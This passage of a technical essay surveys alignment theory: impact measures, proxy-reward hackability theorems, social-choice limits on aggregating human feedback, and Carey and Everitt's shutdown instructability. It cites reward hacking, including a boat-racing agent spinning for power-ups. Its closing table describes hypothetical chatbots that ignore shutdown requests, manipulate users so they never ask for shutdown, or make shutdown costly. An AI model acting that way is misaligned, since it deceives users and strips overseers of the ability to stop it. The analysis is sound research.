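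His count was slightly too high, because Turner also wanted the penalty to be proportional to an impact's size and irreversibility, and a flat penalty is the same for making a paperclip as for paving over a continent. But a designer could multiply any proportional penalty until even the smallest impact is penalized by more than 1, and the agent would still never act. The list didn't require the agent to be useful, and Turner replied that he was thinking about adding that condition.

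Turner's own design used the same number as a failsafe. It measured impacts against a small reference action, such as making one paperclip. If the reference action seemed to have no impact, every action received a penalty of 1.01 and the agent stopped. An agent with perfect control over every particle in the universe could undo anything, so it would trigger the failsafe and do nothing. Turner counted this as passing a test for such agents, but acknowledged that the result was trivial. He later stopped endorsing the list as a way to grade impact measures.

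### Can a measure be objective, safe and useful?

Shah conjectured that no impact measure can have all three of these properties:

- **Objectivity:** it doesn't depend on human values.
- **Safety:** it prevents every catastrophic plan.
- **Non-trivialness:** the agent can still do useful things.

If Shah is right, only trivial agents satisfy the first two conditions, and adding the third makes the set inconsistent. He said he believed this but had not proved it. At other times he described only a strong trade-off, which would mean the requirements are in tension.

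The main argument for the conjecture is that people can care very differently about changes that look alike. Daniel Filan, who hosts the podcast AXRP, gives the example of a butterfly whose flapping wings change the weather all over the Earth a year later. This presumably shouldn't count as a side effect, but an agent that deliberately steers a hurricane into a city should be penalised. It is hard to explain the difference without mentioning that people care about the city. Stuart Armstrong's example is a robot that knocks a bucket of water into a swimming pool. This doesn't matter if the water is ordinary, but it might if it is special in some way.

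Victoria Krakovna, who developed an earlier impact measure at DeepMind, told AXRP that she largely agrees with Shah. She thinks a measure that ignores human values probably can't be useful, but she doesn't think ignoring them is very important. Designers could build preferences into the way the measure represents the world, or give more weight to the options people care about. She is unsure whether this would be easier than teaching an agent human values directly, but thinks a separate term for low impact could at least make the reward function easier to interpret.

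Turner replied that claims about all possible measures require great caution, because people easily mistake "I don't see how to do it" for "it can't be done". He had worked on his proposal for only two months and had already overcome several problems that had seemed impossible. He also said that nobody had found a goal his agent couldn't pursue in a low-impact way, although the penalty did rule out some methods. Shah tentatively suggested designing a robot to care for elderly people as such a goal. He also objected that the agent couldn't stop an asteroid from wiping out humanity, even if it knew that people wanted it to.

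They also disagreed about whether Turner's measure was objective. Turner expected his agent to avoid actions that people disapprove of, because disapproval makes shutdown more likely and so changes what the agent can achieve. Shah argued that this brings in human values, so the more a design relies on it, the less objective the design is. Turner had wanted objectivity because attempts to teach agents human values might fail. He answered that his method didn't require the agent to learn any values.

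Nobody has defined the three properties precisely enough to prove or disprove the conjecture, and the answer depends heavily on how safety is defined. Suppose we call a plan catastrophic if it is unacceptable under at least one conceivable set of values. Then no plan is safe, because we can imagine values under which moving a vase is the worst thing that could happen, and others under which leaving it alone is. The requirements would then be inconsistent merely because of how we defined safety.

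If only outcomes that people actually consider catastrophic count as catastrophes, the conjecture is that any objective limit strict enough to stop every catastrophe also stops the agent from doing anything worthwhile. The hurricane example doesn't show this, because an agent needs extraordinary power to steer a hurricane, and a measure could penalise gaining that power without using any information about the city.

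### Choosing how much harm to tolerate

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) keeps the form of Turner's penalty but gives up objectivity and the guarantee against all harm. It replaces the auxiliary goals with scores from several overseers, which can be smaller AI models. The penalty Δ adds up how much each overseer's score for an action differs from its score for a designated safe baseline action. The agent chooses the action with the highest utility minus λΔ.

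If λ is high enough, the agent provably always takes the baseline action. For example, if an action offers 3 more utility than the baseline and the overseers' scores for the two actions differ by a total of 2, the agent gives up that action once λ reaches 1.5. The threshold for the whole system is the highest ratio of extra utility to total score difference in any situation. This threshold is finite if there are finitely many states and actions, and if at least one overseer always scores each alternative differently from the baseline.

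A cautious enough agent is therefore trivial, and Overman and Bayati make use of this. Provided that the baseline action is harmless, raising λ is certain to stop the harm eventually, so a controller can adjust λ as the agent works. The operators choose a tolerable average loss α, and after each step λ changes by η × (loss − α), where η sets the speed of adjustment. If λ starts at λ<sub>0</sub> and the threshold is λ̄, the average loss over n steps is at most

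α + ((λ̄ − λ<sub>0</sub>)/η + 1)/n,

even if an adversary chooses the situations.

The experiment used a text adventure from MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark that tracks harm, deception and other ethical violations. Each setting had ten runs of 100 steps.

| Setting | Violation rate | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always the baseline action | 0% | 35.0 |
| Target of 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| Target of 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
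| Target of 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 |

The 15% target reduced violations by about two fifths with no apparent loss of reward, since the difference was well within the variation between runs. Eliminating violations altogether lowered reward by about 19 points compared with no penalty.

The agent missed the 5% target, but the guarantee is loose over only 100 steps. With η = 0.1, λ<sub>0</sub> = 0 and a threshold of 1, for instance, the formula allows an extra 11 percentage points. Overman and Bayati caution that their method is less suitable for extremely rare catastrophes. An agent can keep its average loss below the target and still cause a catastrophe, which Shah's safety condition would forbid.

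### A reward that never misleads

Shah's conjecture is informal, but there is a theorem about the second kind of guarantee. Designers can rarely write down everything they want, so they train agents on a *proxy reward* that stands in for the true one. In one case of *reward hacking*, an agent in a boat-racing game learned to spin in circles collecting power-ups instead of following the track.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, worked out when a proxy could rule it out completely. They use three definitions:

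- Two reward functions are *hackable* if there are two policies that they rank in opposite orders. Otherwise they are *unhackable*.
- A reward function is *trivial* if it gives every policy the same expected total reward.
- Two reward functions are *equivalent* if they rank all policies the same way.

A trivial proxy can't mislead an agent because it doesn't favour any policy. An equivalent proxy can't either, but it has to rank all policies exactly as the true reward does. A designer would like a proxy in between, which leaves out some details and is still safe to optimise.

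A proxy reward that leaves out part of what the owner wants can still seem unhackable. For example, a robot might clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner would prefer. But if the proxy rewards the attic and the bedroom equally and leaves out the kitchen, it never ranks one choice of rooms above another that the owner values more.

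That changes if the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy cleans only the attic, half the time. It scores 0.5 on both rewards. Another policy cleans the attic 40% of the time and always cleans the kitchen, so it scores 0.4 on the proxy and 1.4 on the true reward. The proxy ranks the first policy higher, even though the second is much better.

Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all stochastic policies, two reward functions are unhackable only if they are equivalent or at least one of them is trivial. So unless the true reward is trivial, no proxy can meet all three requirements of being non-trivial, unhackable and not equivalent to the true reward.

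### Why leaving anything out makes a proxy hackable

The proof relies on the fact that a policy's value depends linearly on how often it takes each action. Let F(s, a) be the expected number of times a policy takes action a in state s, with later visits discounted. The policy's value is then

J = Σ<sub>s,a</sub> R(s, a) × F(s, a).

The simplest case is an agent that chooses once between two actions and takes the first with probability p. If the true reward is 3 for the first action and 1 for the second, the policy's true value is 3p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 2p. If the proxy gives x for the first action and y for the second, its value is y + (x − y)p. There are three possibilities:

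- If x > y, both values rise with p, so the rewards are equivalent.
- If x < y, one value rises as the other falls, so they are hackable.
- If x = y, the proxy is trivial.

With three actions, we can draw the policies as points in a triangle. Suppose the vase robot can carry the vase to the table (true reward 1), leave it on the shelf (0.75) or smash it (0). The proxy gives 1 for an intact vase and 0 for a smashed one. Policies with the same true value lie on a straight line across the triangle, as do policies with the same proxy value, but the two sets of lines run in different directions.

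Where two such lines cross, they divide the area around them into four wedges. In two of these, one value is higher than at the crossing and the other is lower, so any policy there forms a reversed pair with the policy at the crossing. For example, if the robot leaves the vase on the shelf, the true value is 0.75 and the proxy value is 1. If it carries the vase to the table 90% of the time and smashes it 10% of the time, both values are 0.9, which is higher than the shelf policy's true value but lower than its proxy value.

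The lines cross unless they are parallel, in which case the two rewards agree on every comparison or disagree on every one. The general proof is similar, but uses visit frequencies instead of action probabilities and flat surfaces instead of lines.

The argument applies to any part of the policy space that has some volume, however small. A designer therefore can't avoid its conclusion by considering only policies that are nearly optimal on the proxy, or only policies that are almost deterministic.

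### Restricting the agent to a few policies

The vase robot's proxy is safe if the robot must choose one of the three actions with certainty. The proxy then ranks the table and the shelf equally and puts smashing last, so it never reverses the true order. It is neither trivial nor equivalent to the true reward.

Skalse and colleagues use a general version of this idea to find safe proxies for finite sets of policies. They gradually change the true reward into its opposite and stop as soon as two policies tie. For the robot, this could mean raising the reward for the shelf from 0.75 to 1. Raising it any further would rank the shelf above the table and make the proxy hackable.

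*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) shows that their theorem needed a small correction, since it must require that the policies' visit frequencies do not all lie on one line. In the two-action example they do, so allowing only a few values of p doesn't create a useful safe proxy, because gradually changing the reward into its opposite makes every policy tie at once.

Even when safe proxies exist, there may be few ways to simplify the true reward. Skalse and colleagues examined a world with two states and two actions, which has four deterministic policies. Reward functions can produce 12 of the 24 possible strict rankings of these policies. Apart from making all four policies equal, the only way to simplify each of these 12 rankings is to make one particular pair equal and leave the other comparisons unchanged. Their method of constructing a simplification also starts from the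 true reward, which a designer who needs a proxy usually doesn't have.

### Weaker guarantees for proxies

A hackable proxy doesn't always lead to hacking. Skalse and colleagues say their definition is arguably too strict, because it counts pairs of policies that the proxy and the true reward rank in opposite orders, even if an agent would almost certainly never encounter them. For example, a robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to find a policy that solves climate change but leaves the dishes dirty, yet such a policy would be enough to make its reward hackable.

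*Correlated Proxies* (2024) also finds the definition too restrictive. It instead considers proxies that correlate with the true reward under a reference policy, and judges whether optimisation has made things worse by comparing the result with that policy. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) extends this by training an agent against a set of plausible proxies.

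*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that its repaired proxy is unhackable over just two policies, the reference policy and the best policy according to the proxy. This guarantee is much narrower than the original, but it covers the comparison between the agent a designer started with and the one that optimising the proxy would produce, which matters a great deal to the designer.

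Designers can also limit how hard they optimise. According to a theorem in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025), under general conditions the true reward only rises, only falls, or changes direction exactly once as optimisation gets stronger. If it rises and then falls, a single level of optimisation gives the highest true reward, and designers can stop there.

### When the agent's model of the world is wrong

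An agent with the correct reward can still be misled if it plans with an inaccurate model of its environment. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* calls two models *exploitable* if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. Over any set of policies with some volume, two models can avoid being exploitable only if they rank all the policies in the same order or one of them values every policy equally. Restricting the agent to finitely many policies doesn't always help, because a policy's value isn't linear in the model's probabilities.

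The paper therefore allows small mistakes. It ignores a reversal unless each model puts the difference between the two policies at more than ε. Suppose the reward per step is between 0 and 1, and the two models' predictions for the next state never differ by more than δ in total probability. Then no larger reversal is possible if the agent's planning horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is at most

H = [1 + ε + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2.

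If ε is 1 and the models differ by at most 1%, the agent can safely plan about 11 steps ahead. Reducing the difference to 0.01% extends this to 101 steps. But for any fixed error in the model, the horizon H shrinks to 1 as ε approaches zero. An agent with a horizon of 1 considers only its next reward, so it can't be misled by a model's wrong predictions about what happens afterwards.

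## Must an agent that serves many people end up serving one of them?

The results on proxy rewards assume one true reward function. But an agent that works for a household, a company or the public serves people who want different things, so its designer needs an *aggregation rule*, which combines everyone's preferences into a single ranking for the agent to act on.

The obvious rule is majority vote, and it can fail with only three people. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cara share the vase robot but disagree about where the vase should go:

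| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | table | shelf | windowsill |
| Ben | shelf | windowsill | table |
| Cara | windowsill | table | shelf |

For the vase, Ann and Cara prefer the table to the shelf, Ann and Ben prefer the shelf to the windowsill, and Ben and Cara prefer the windowsill to the table. Each person's ranking is consistent, but the majority's preferences form a circle, called a *Condorcet cycle*. A robot that moved the vase whenever a majority preferred another place would never stop.

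### How Arrow's conditions produce a dictator

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow asked whether any other rule would do better. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, set out his conditions:

- **Any preferences:** the rule works for every combination of individual rankings.
- **A proper ranking:** the collective ranking is complete and transitive.
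- **Pareto:** if everyone prefers A to B, the rule ranks A above B.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** the rule's ranking of A and B depends only on how each person ranks A and B, and not on what anyone thinks of C.

Arrow proved that with three or more options and a finite number of people, only a dictatorship meets all four conditions. The rule ranks A above B whenever the dictator prefers A to B, whatever everyone else wants.

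A group is *decisive* if the rule ranks one option above another whenever all the group's members do. By Pareto, the group of everyone is decisive. We show that this group can be shrunk to one person and still be decisive. For brevity, we assume that nobody's ranking contains ties.

First, a group's power over one pair of options extends to every pair. Suppose the rule ranks the table above the shelf when everyone in some group prefers the table and everyone else prefers the shelf. Now let the group's members rank the table first, the shelf second and the windowsill third. Let everyone else put the shelf first and order the other two as they like. The rule still ranks the table above the shelf, by independence, and the shelf above the windowsill, by Pareto. By transitivity, it therefore ranks the table above the windowsill, even if everyone outside the group disagrees. The same argument with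 the options swapped covers the other pairs, so the group is decisive.

Second, any decisive group of two or more people contains a smaller one. Suppose Ann and Ben are decisive together, and the three housemates have the rankings in the table above. Ann and Ben both prefer the shelf to the windowsill, so the rule ranks the shelf above the windowsill. That leaves two possibilities:

- The rule ranks the table above the windowsill. Only Ann prefers the table, so Ann is decisive on her own.
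- The rule ranks the windowsill at least as high as the table. The shelf is then above the table by transitivity. Only Ben prefers the shelf to the table, so Ben is decisive on his own.

We can divide a larger decisive group in the same way, giving one part Ann's ranking, the other part Ben's, and everyone outside the group Cara's. Repeating this leaves a single decisive person, who is the dictator. The same three rankings that produce a circle under majority voting force the rule to favor either Ann or Ben.

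### Honest voters and ignored ones

Another theorem concerns people who misreport their preferences. Suppose a rule picks a single winner from any combination of rankings, at least three options can win, and nobody can ever get a winner they like better by lying. Allan Gibbard (1973) and Mark Satterthwaite (1975) proved that the rule must be a dictatorship. The dictator has no reason to lie because they already get their first choice, and nobody else has a reason to lie because they can't affect the result. A rule that always picks the same winner also gives people no reason to lie, but it fails the requirement that at least three options can win.

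Dropping Arrow's Pareto condition doesn't help. Robert Wilson (1972) kept the other three conditions and required only that the rule not fix the order of any pair in advance, so that for any A and B, some combination of preferences ranks A at least as high as B. He found that with three or more options, the only rules left are a dictatorship, a rule that reverses one person's preferences, and a rule that ties every option whatever people want. The last gives the robot a constant utility function. Without Wilson's extra condition, a fixed ranking such as alphabetical order also passes. It ignores everyone's preferences too, but the robot could still use it to decide where to put the vase.

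### Adding up what people want

Arrow's rule uses only rankings, which don't show how strongly anyone prefers one option to another. John Harsanyi (1955) started instead from preferences over gambles. He assumed that each person and the group satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, and that everyone accepts the same probabilities. He also assumed a version of Pareto in which the group likes one gamble at least as much as another if everyone does, and strictly prefers it if someone also strictly prefers it. He proved that the group's utility must then be a weighted sum of individual utilities, and that under this version of Pareto the weights can all be positive.

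Suppose the housemates have these utilities:

| | Table | Shelf | Windowsill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Ben | 0 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Cara | 0.3 | 0 | 1 |
| Sum with equal weights | 1.3 | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| Sum if Cara counts three times | 1.9 | 1.9 | 3.2 |

The rankings are the same as before, but the circle is gone and nobody is a dictator. But the theorem doesn't provide the weights. The vase goes on the shelf if everyone has equal weight, and on the windowsill if Cara has triple weight.

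The result also depends on shared beliefs. Suppose Ann is 90% sure that it will rain tomorrow, Ben is 90% sure that it won't, and they want the robot to arrange a bet between them. The winner gains 1 unit of utility and the loser loses 2. Each expects 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.7, so both want the bet. But if the robot weights their utilities equally, the bet is worth 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 2 = −0.5 whether or not it rains, so the robot would reject it whatever probability it assigned to rain.

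To agree to the bet, the robot has to give one person more than two thirds of the weight. If the loser loses 8 instead of 2, Ann and Ben still both want the bet, but the robot now has to give one of them more than eight ninths of the weight. As people become surer of conflicting forecasts, examples like this push the robot towards serving one person.

Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser (1979) showed that no rule that combines people's beliefs and values separately can simultaneously handle every combination of beliefs and values, respect unanimous preferences, accept any probabilities that everyone shares, and avoid taking its probabilities from a single person. Philippe Mongin (1995) showed that even one fixed group, if its members' beliefs and values differ enough, must copy one member in order to maximise expected utility and respect unanimous strict preferences. If the group must also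 respect preferences that some members hold and the others don't oppose, it cannot meet all these requirements.

The bet suggests weakening the requirement that the robot follow unanimous preferences. Ann and Ben agree only because at least one of them is badly wrong about the weather, which Mongin later called "spurious unanimity". A designer can reasonably let the robot use its own forecast and refuse the bet, but the robot will then sometimes overrule everyone.

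### When the agent affects who will exist

Harsanyi takes the list of people as given. In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, Eckersley (2019) considers systems, such as those that allocate medical resources, whose decisions affect how many people will live and how well. He sets Arrow's theorem aside because some of its constraints, such as the ban on comparing different people's preferences, may not apply to AI, and turns instead to the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius's theorems about ranking whole populations.

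Four plausible conditions lead to another circle. Start with a population whose members all have very high welfare, say 1,000 people at 100.

1. Raising them to 101 and adding many people with lives barely worth living, at 1, doesn't make things worse.
2. If there are enough new people, putting everyone at 2 is at least as good as this unequal population.
3. Raising everyone from 2 to 3 is better.
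4. But some population with very high welfare is at least as good as *any* population with very low positive welfare. If the original 1,000 people are such a population, they are at least as good as the huge one at 3.

No complete and transitive ranking satisfies all four conditions. Here the requirements are inconsistent, and a dictator wouldn't resolve them.

Eckersley's own theorems give the minimum uncertainty an agent needs to avoid committing to a violation. If the agent may leave pairs unranked, it must do so for at least two of the comparisons in the circle. It may instead assign probabilities to different rankings. Every ranking violates at least one of the *n* conditions, so the conditions' probabilities of being violated add up to at least 1. At least one condition must therefore have a probability of 1/*n* or more, which is 25% for the four conditions here.

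Learning the objective from human feedback doesn't avoid this problem if the result is still a complete ranking of populations. But a reward model that scores a chatbot's answers to its users ranks something much narrower. Eckersley also conjectures that powerful agents that are certain of their open-ended objectives will nearly always try to disempower others, while uncertain agents will disempower only those that threaten a wide range of objectives. He doesn't prove either claim, and he acknowledges that an uncertain agent still needs some way to choose an action. One of his suggestions is to do nothing, which would again make the agent trivial.

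### Do Arrow's conditions fit human feedback?

Developers commonly train language models with *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. People compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model learns to produce responses that score well. When people disagree, the reward model has to combine their preferences.

Mishra (2023), in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, applies Arrow's theorem to the people giving feedback and concludes that no voting rule can align a model while respecting democratic norms. The theorem is correct, but it excludes only rules that meet all its conditions, and a rule that violates Arrow's independence condition can still treat every rater equally. Mishra also notes that the ban on dictators is weak, because a rule that gave all the power to two raters would satisfy it.

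Mishra makes a second argument from a theorem by Amartya Sen about private choices. If two people each have the final say over at least one pair of options, some combinations of preferences force a conflict with Pareto. In Mishra's example, two raters consider three statements about a political party, which are (1) it is fascist, (2) it isn't, and (3) it's complicated. Rater A ranks them 3, 1, 2, and rater B ranks them 2, 3, 1. Their private choices put 3 above 1 and 2 above 3. But these preferences don't conflict with Pareto, since the ranking 2, 3, 1 respects both choices and everything the raters agree on. There would be a conflict if B ranked the statements 1, 2, 3 and A had the final say between 1 and 3. Both raters would then prefer 1 to 2, and no ranking can put 1 above 2, 2 above 3, and 3 above 1.

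Mishra infers from this that developers can align models only with particular groups or on particular matters. Sen's theorem supports that conclusion only if the system must let people decide such matters for each other's conversations as well as their own. A model that answers each user differently doesn't have to let one user decide for another.

Conitzer and colleagues draw a more practical conclusion from Arrow's theorem, though they prove no new one. They conclude that we should give up independence to avoid dictators and people with vetoes. According to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a 2026 survey by Halpern, Micha and colleagues, standard reward learning already gives up independence. It usually assumes the *Bradley–Terry model*, in which the probability that someone prefers response y to response z is σ(r(y) − r(z)), where r is the reward and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−x</sup>).

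Suppose there is unlimited data and the reward model can give each response any score. At the best fit, for every response y,

average of P(y preferred to z) = average of σ(r(y) − r(z)),

where both averages are over the responses z used for comparison. The left side is y's *Borda score*, its chance of beating a randomly chosen response. The right side rises with r(y), so the reward model ranks responses by their Borda scores. This rule has no dictator, and Arrow's theorem doesn't apply to it because it violates independence.

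### What it costs to drop independence

Without independence, many rules are available, and they can disagree completely. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters:

| Voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

The Borda count, instant runoff and ranked pairs each choose a different winner. The Borda count gives 2 points for a first place and 1 for a second, so C wins with 25 points to B's 24 and A's 20. Instant runoff eliminates C, which has the fewest first places, and then A beats B by 12 to 11. Ranked pairs discards the narrowest victory in the majority cycle, A over B, and ranks B first.

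The Borda result also depends on A, even though A loses. C ranks ahead of B when A is available, but B beats C by 13 to 10 if A is removed.

This makes Borda vulnerable to near-copies, which language models easily produce by rephrasing an answer. Suppose 55 of 100 raters prefer response A to response B. Now add a near-copy of B that every rater ranks just below B. A gets 2 points from each of its 55 supporters, or 110. B gets 1 point from each of them and 2 from each of the other 45, or 145, so B now wins. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to responses with many close neighbours. But developers then have to decide what counts as close, and this choice can also affect the result.

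### Reward models that overrule everyone

Borda respects unanimous preferences, but a real reward model can't score each response separately. It has to generalise to new responses, so it scores responses by their features. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, studied *linear* reward models, which multiply each feature by a fixed weight and add the results. They proved that a broad class of training methods, including Bradley–Terry, can violate Pareto with these models.

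An example based on their proof uses two features, length and accuracy. Response a has length 2 and accuracy 1, b has 1 and 1, and c has 0 and 0. Two thirds of the raters like both features but care three times as much about accuracy as about length, so they rank a first and c last. The others dislike length and don't care about accuracy, so they rank c first and a last.

The best Bradley–Terry fit spaces the three rewards evenly. Going from b to a adds one unit of length, while going from c to b adds one unit of length and one of accuracy. For both steps to be worth the same, accuracy must have a weight of 0, and length gets a weight of about 0.47.

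Suppose we now add a very close copy of each response, so that the weights barely change. The copies of a and b are slightly shorter than the originals. The copy of c is 0.01 shorter and 0.005 more accurate. Everyone prefers this copy to c, because the first group gains 3 × 0.005 = 0.015 from accuracy and loses only 0.01 from length, while the second group likes that it is shorter. But the reward model scores it lower than c, because it has learned to reward length and ignore accuracy.

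Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, note that the original proof contains an incorrect value but that the result still holds once the value is corrected. The weights above avoid the problem.

This is a failure of the training method, because a useful rule can satisfy the requirements. Ge and colleagues construct one from the *Copeland rule*, which ranks responses by how many others they beat in majority votes. For each position in the ranking, their version considers only the responses that a linear reward can place there without overruling a unanimous preference, and it picks the one with the highest Copeland score. It reproduces the majority's ranking whenever there is no cycle and a linear reward can represent that ranking. The rule requires the majority's preference on each pair and a record of which preferences are unanimous.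 Ge and colleagues prove that a linear rule that uses only majority preferences must sometimes violate Pareto.

More flexible reward models don't necessarily solve the problem. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, prove that violations remain possible for polynomial rewards of any fixed degree, and for small neural networks with bounded parameters and any fixed width of at least 2. The number of responses their polynomial counterexample needs rises with the degree, from 8 for degree 2 to 112 for degree 10. A very flexible model may therefore avoid violations on a particular dataset, but no fixed degree rules them out on every dataset.

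They treat principles such as helpfulness and harmlessness as the voters. Principles fit their assumptions better than human raters, who rarely all agree. A violation then means that a less helpful and more toxic response can get a higher reward.

They also show that linear reward models always respect unanimous preferences if the feature differences between compared options all have the same length and cover every direction evenly. Real datasets don't meet these conditions, but developers could reweight or collect comparisons to come closer. Even then, the reward model can contradict a consistent majority. All these results assume fixed features, but developers often train the features along with the reward, so the theorems don't show how often real reward models contradict unanimous preferences.

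Nasipuri and colleagues measure how much the scores of responses in existing data must change to meet the requirements, by finding the smallest total correction that respects unanimous and majority preferences. The requirement to follow majorities has no effect when majority preferences form a cycle, so they discard enough of those preferences to break the cycle and enforce the rest. The corrections exist only for responses in the data. For new responses, developers have only the linear part of the score, which can still get comparisons wrong. A second method penalises those mistakes directly. On a dataset of real preferences, it reduced violations by 16% compared with ordinary Bradley–Terry training, but many remained.

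### Measuring how much people care

Adding up utilities, as Harsanyi proposed, requires knowing how strongly each person prefers one option to another, which comparisons don't record. Suppose six raters prefer response A by 1 unit each and four prefer response B by 10. B is better by 34 units in total. If the six prefer A by 10 and the four prefer B by 1, A is better by 56. The raters vote 6 to 4 for A in both cases.

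Halpern and colleagues report that asking each rater for two comparisons instead of one can reveal how preferences are distributed, under certain assumptions about the raters. Developers could also ask for ratings, but then people have a reason to exaggerate. In an example from Conitzer and colleagues, one rater thinks a response deserves 3 out of 10 and two others give it 6. If the first rater is honest, the average is 5, but they can bring it down to 4, closer to what they want, by answering 0. Even if everyone rates honestly, one person's 6 may not mean the same as another's.

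### Limiting what people can prefer

With the median instead of the average, the first rater gains nothing by exaggerating, because the result is 6 either way. This avoids the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem by restricting raters' preferences. Each rater must have an ideal score and, of any two results on the same side of it, prefer the closer one.

A similar restriction helps majority voting. Suppose the table, shelf and windowsill lie along a line, and each person likes places less the further they are from their favourite in either direction. Such preferences are called *single-peaked*, and with an odd number of people they never produce a majority cycle. Ann's and Ben's rankings fit this pattern, but Cara's doesn't, because she puts the middle place last. If she ranked the windowsill first, the shelf second and the table third, the shelf would beat both other places by two votes to one.

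This works when people disagree about one thing, such as how cautious a robot should be. It generally fails when they disagree about several things at once, as raters of chatbot responses do. A designer can't change people's preferences to make it work.

### Letting chance decide

A reward model must put responses in a single order, so it can't represent a Condorcet cycle. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) treats this as a basic limit of reward models and then considers *Nash learning from human feedback*, which doesn't use a reward model. In this method, two policies compete to produce the response people are more likely to prefer, and the goal of training is a policy that no other can beat on average.

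If the list of responses is fixed and training has no other constraints, the result is a *maximal lottery*. In the three-person cycle, it chooses each place a third of the time. In the 23-voter example, A beats B by 1 vote, B beats C by 3 and C beats A by 7. The lottery chooses A with probability 3/11, B with 7/11 and C with 1/11. Its expected margin against a rival that always offers A is (7 × −1 + 1 × 7)/11 = 0, and it is also 0 against a rival that always offers B or always offers C.

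Halpern and colleagues bound how far maximal lotteries can fall short of the highest average utility any policy could achieve. They assume that raters follow the Bradley–Terry model with utilities between 0 and 1, and η measures how reliably raters choose the response they like better. For large η, the highest possible average utility is at most about η/2 times what maximal lotteries achieve, even in the worst case. No method can guarantee a lower ratio when each rater provides one comparison. For ordinary reward learning without a penalty for changing the model, the worst-case ratio is at least about η.

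A lottery can give different answers to the same question, including ones that most people like less than an available alternative. Adding near-copies of an option can still change the odds, and people can still misreport their preferences. Gibbard showed in 1977 that if a randomised rule makes honesty the best policy and never chooses an option when everyone prefers another, it must pick a person at random, with fixed probabilities, and select that person's first choice. Such a rule follows one person's preferences in each decision, though it can serve everyone over many decisions.

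## How can researchers tell that a specification is vacuous?

A constant reward, a flat penalty of 1.01 and a dictator are easy to recognise as trivial once someone has pointed them out. To find such solutions earlier, researchers can put a specification through four tests:

1. Try every known trivial agent. If one passes, an agent can satisfy the specification without being useful.
2. Delete one condition at a time and look for agents that get in as a result. If there are none, the condition was redundant.
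3. If two conditions seem to go together, look for a model in which an agent meets one and fails the other.
4. Look for a useful agent that passes. Finding one shows that the conditions are consistent and have more than degenerate solutions. Failing to find one proves nothing without a theorem.

### A definition to test

Shutdown instructability, as Carey and Everitt define it, is precise enough for all four tests. In their model, the agent acts, a human either asks it to shut down or doesn't, and the agent acts again. We write H = 0 for a request to shut down, S = 0 if the agent and any sub-agents shut down, and U for the human's utility. In symbols, the three conditions are:

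- **Obedience:** P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1. The "do" stands for stepping in and making the request, whatever the human would have chosen. An obedient agent would therefore shut down if asked, even if nobody ever asks.
- **Vigilance:** the human asks for shutdown whenever E[U | x] < E[U<sub>S=0</sub> | x]. Here x is everything the human can observe, and U<sub>S=0</sub> is the utility the human would get if the agent shut down. The agent has to ensure vigilance with probability 1.
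- **Caution:** E[U<sub>S=0</sub>] ≥ 0, so shutting down does no harm on balance.

Vigilance, obedience and caution together guarantee that E[U] ≥ 0. Suppose that after some observation x, the human's expected utility were lower than under shutdown. A vigilant human would then ask for shutdown, and an obedient agent would comply, so the human would get exactly what shutdown gives, which contradicts the assumption. So E[U | x] ≥ E[U<sub>S=0</sub> | x] for every x. Averaging over x gives E[U] ≥ E[U<sub>S=0</sub>], and by caution the right side is at least 0.

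Carey and Everitt's running example is a chatbot trained to keep people talking as long as possible. Suppose a conversation is worth 1 to half its users and −3 to the other half, users can normally tell which group they belong to, and shutting down is worth 0.

### Running the four tests

A chatbot that always shuts down satisfies shutdown instructability but is worth nothing to anyone. The human can also be trivial. Carey and Everitt note that someone who always asks for shutdown counts as vigilant. With such a person, any obedient chatbot passes if it can shut down without causing harm, even if it would do enormous damage when left running. Shutdown instructability depends on both the agent and the human, so a result with one overseer may not carry over to another.

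Whether this makes the definition vacuous depends on its purpose. The definition works as a guarantee against harm, because a chatbot that is always off harms nobody, but it doesn't describe a useful agent under human control. Carey and Everitt's assumption of "no indiscriminate shutdown" hardly helps. It requires only that the probability of shutdown be less than 1, so a chatbot that stays on for one conversation in a million satisfies it.

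Deleting the conditions one at a time lets in three harmful chatbots:

| Condition deleted | What the new chatbot does | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Obedience | It ignores the unhappy users who ask it to stop. | 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 3 = −1 |
| Vigilance | It persuades unhappy users that the conversation is good for them, so nobody asks. | −1 |
| Caution | It first arranges for its own shutdown to cost the user 10, so nobody has a reason to ask. | −1 |

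Each of the three conditions keeps out something harmful. But whichever one we delete, the chatbot that always shuts down still passes the other two, so no condition requires the agent to be useful.

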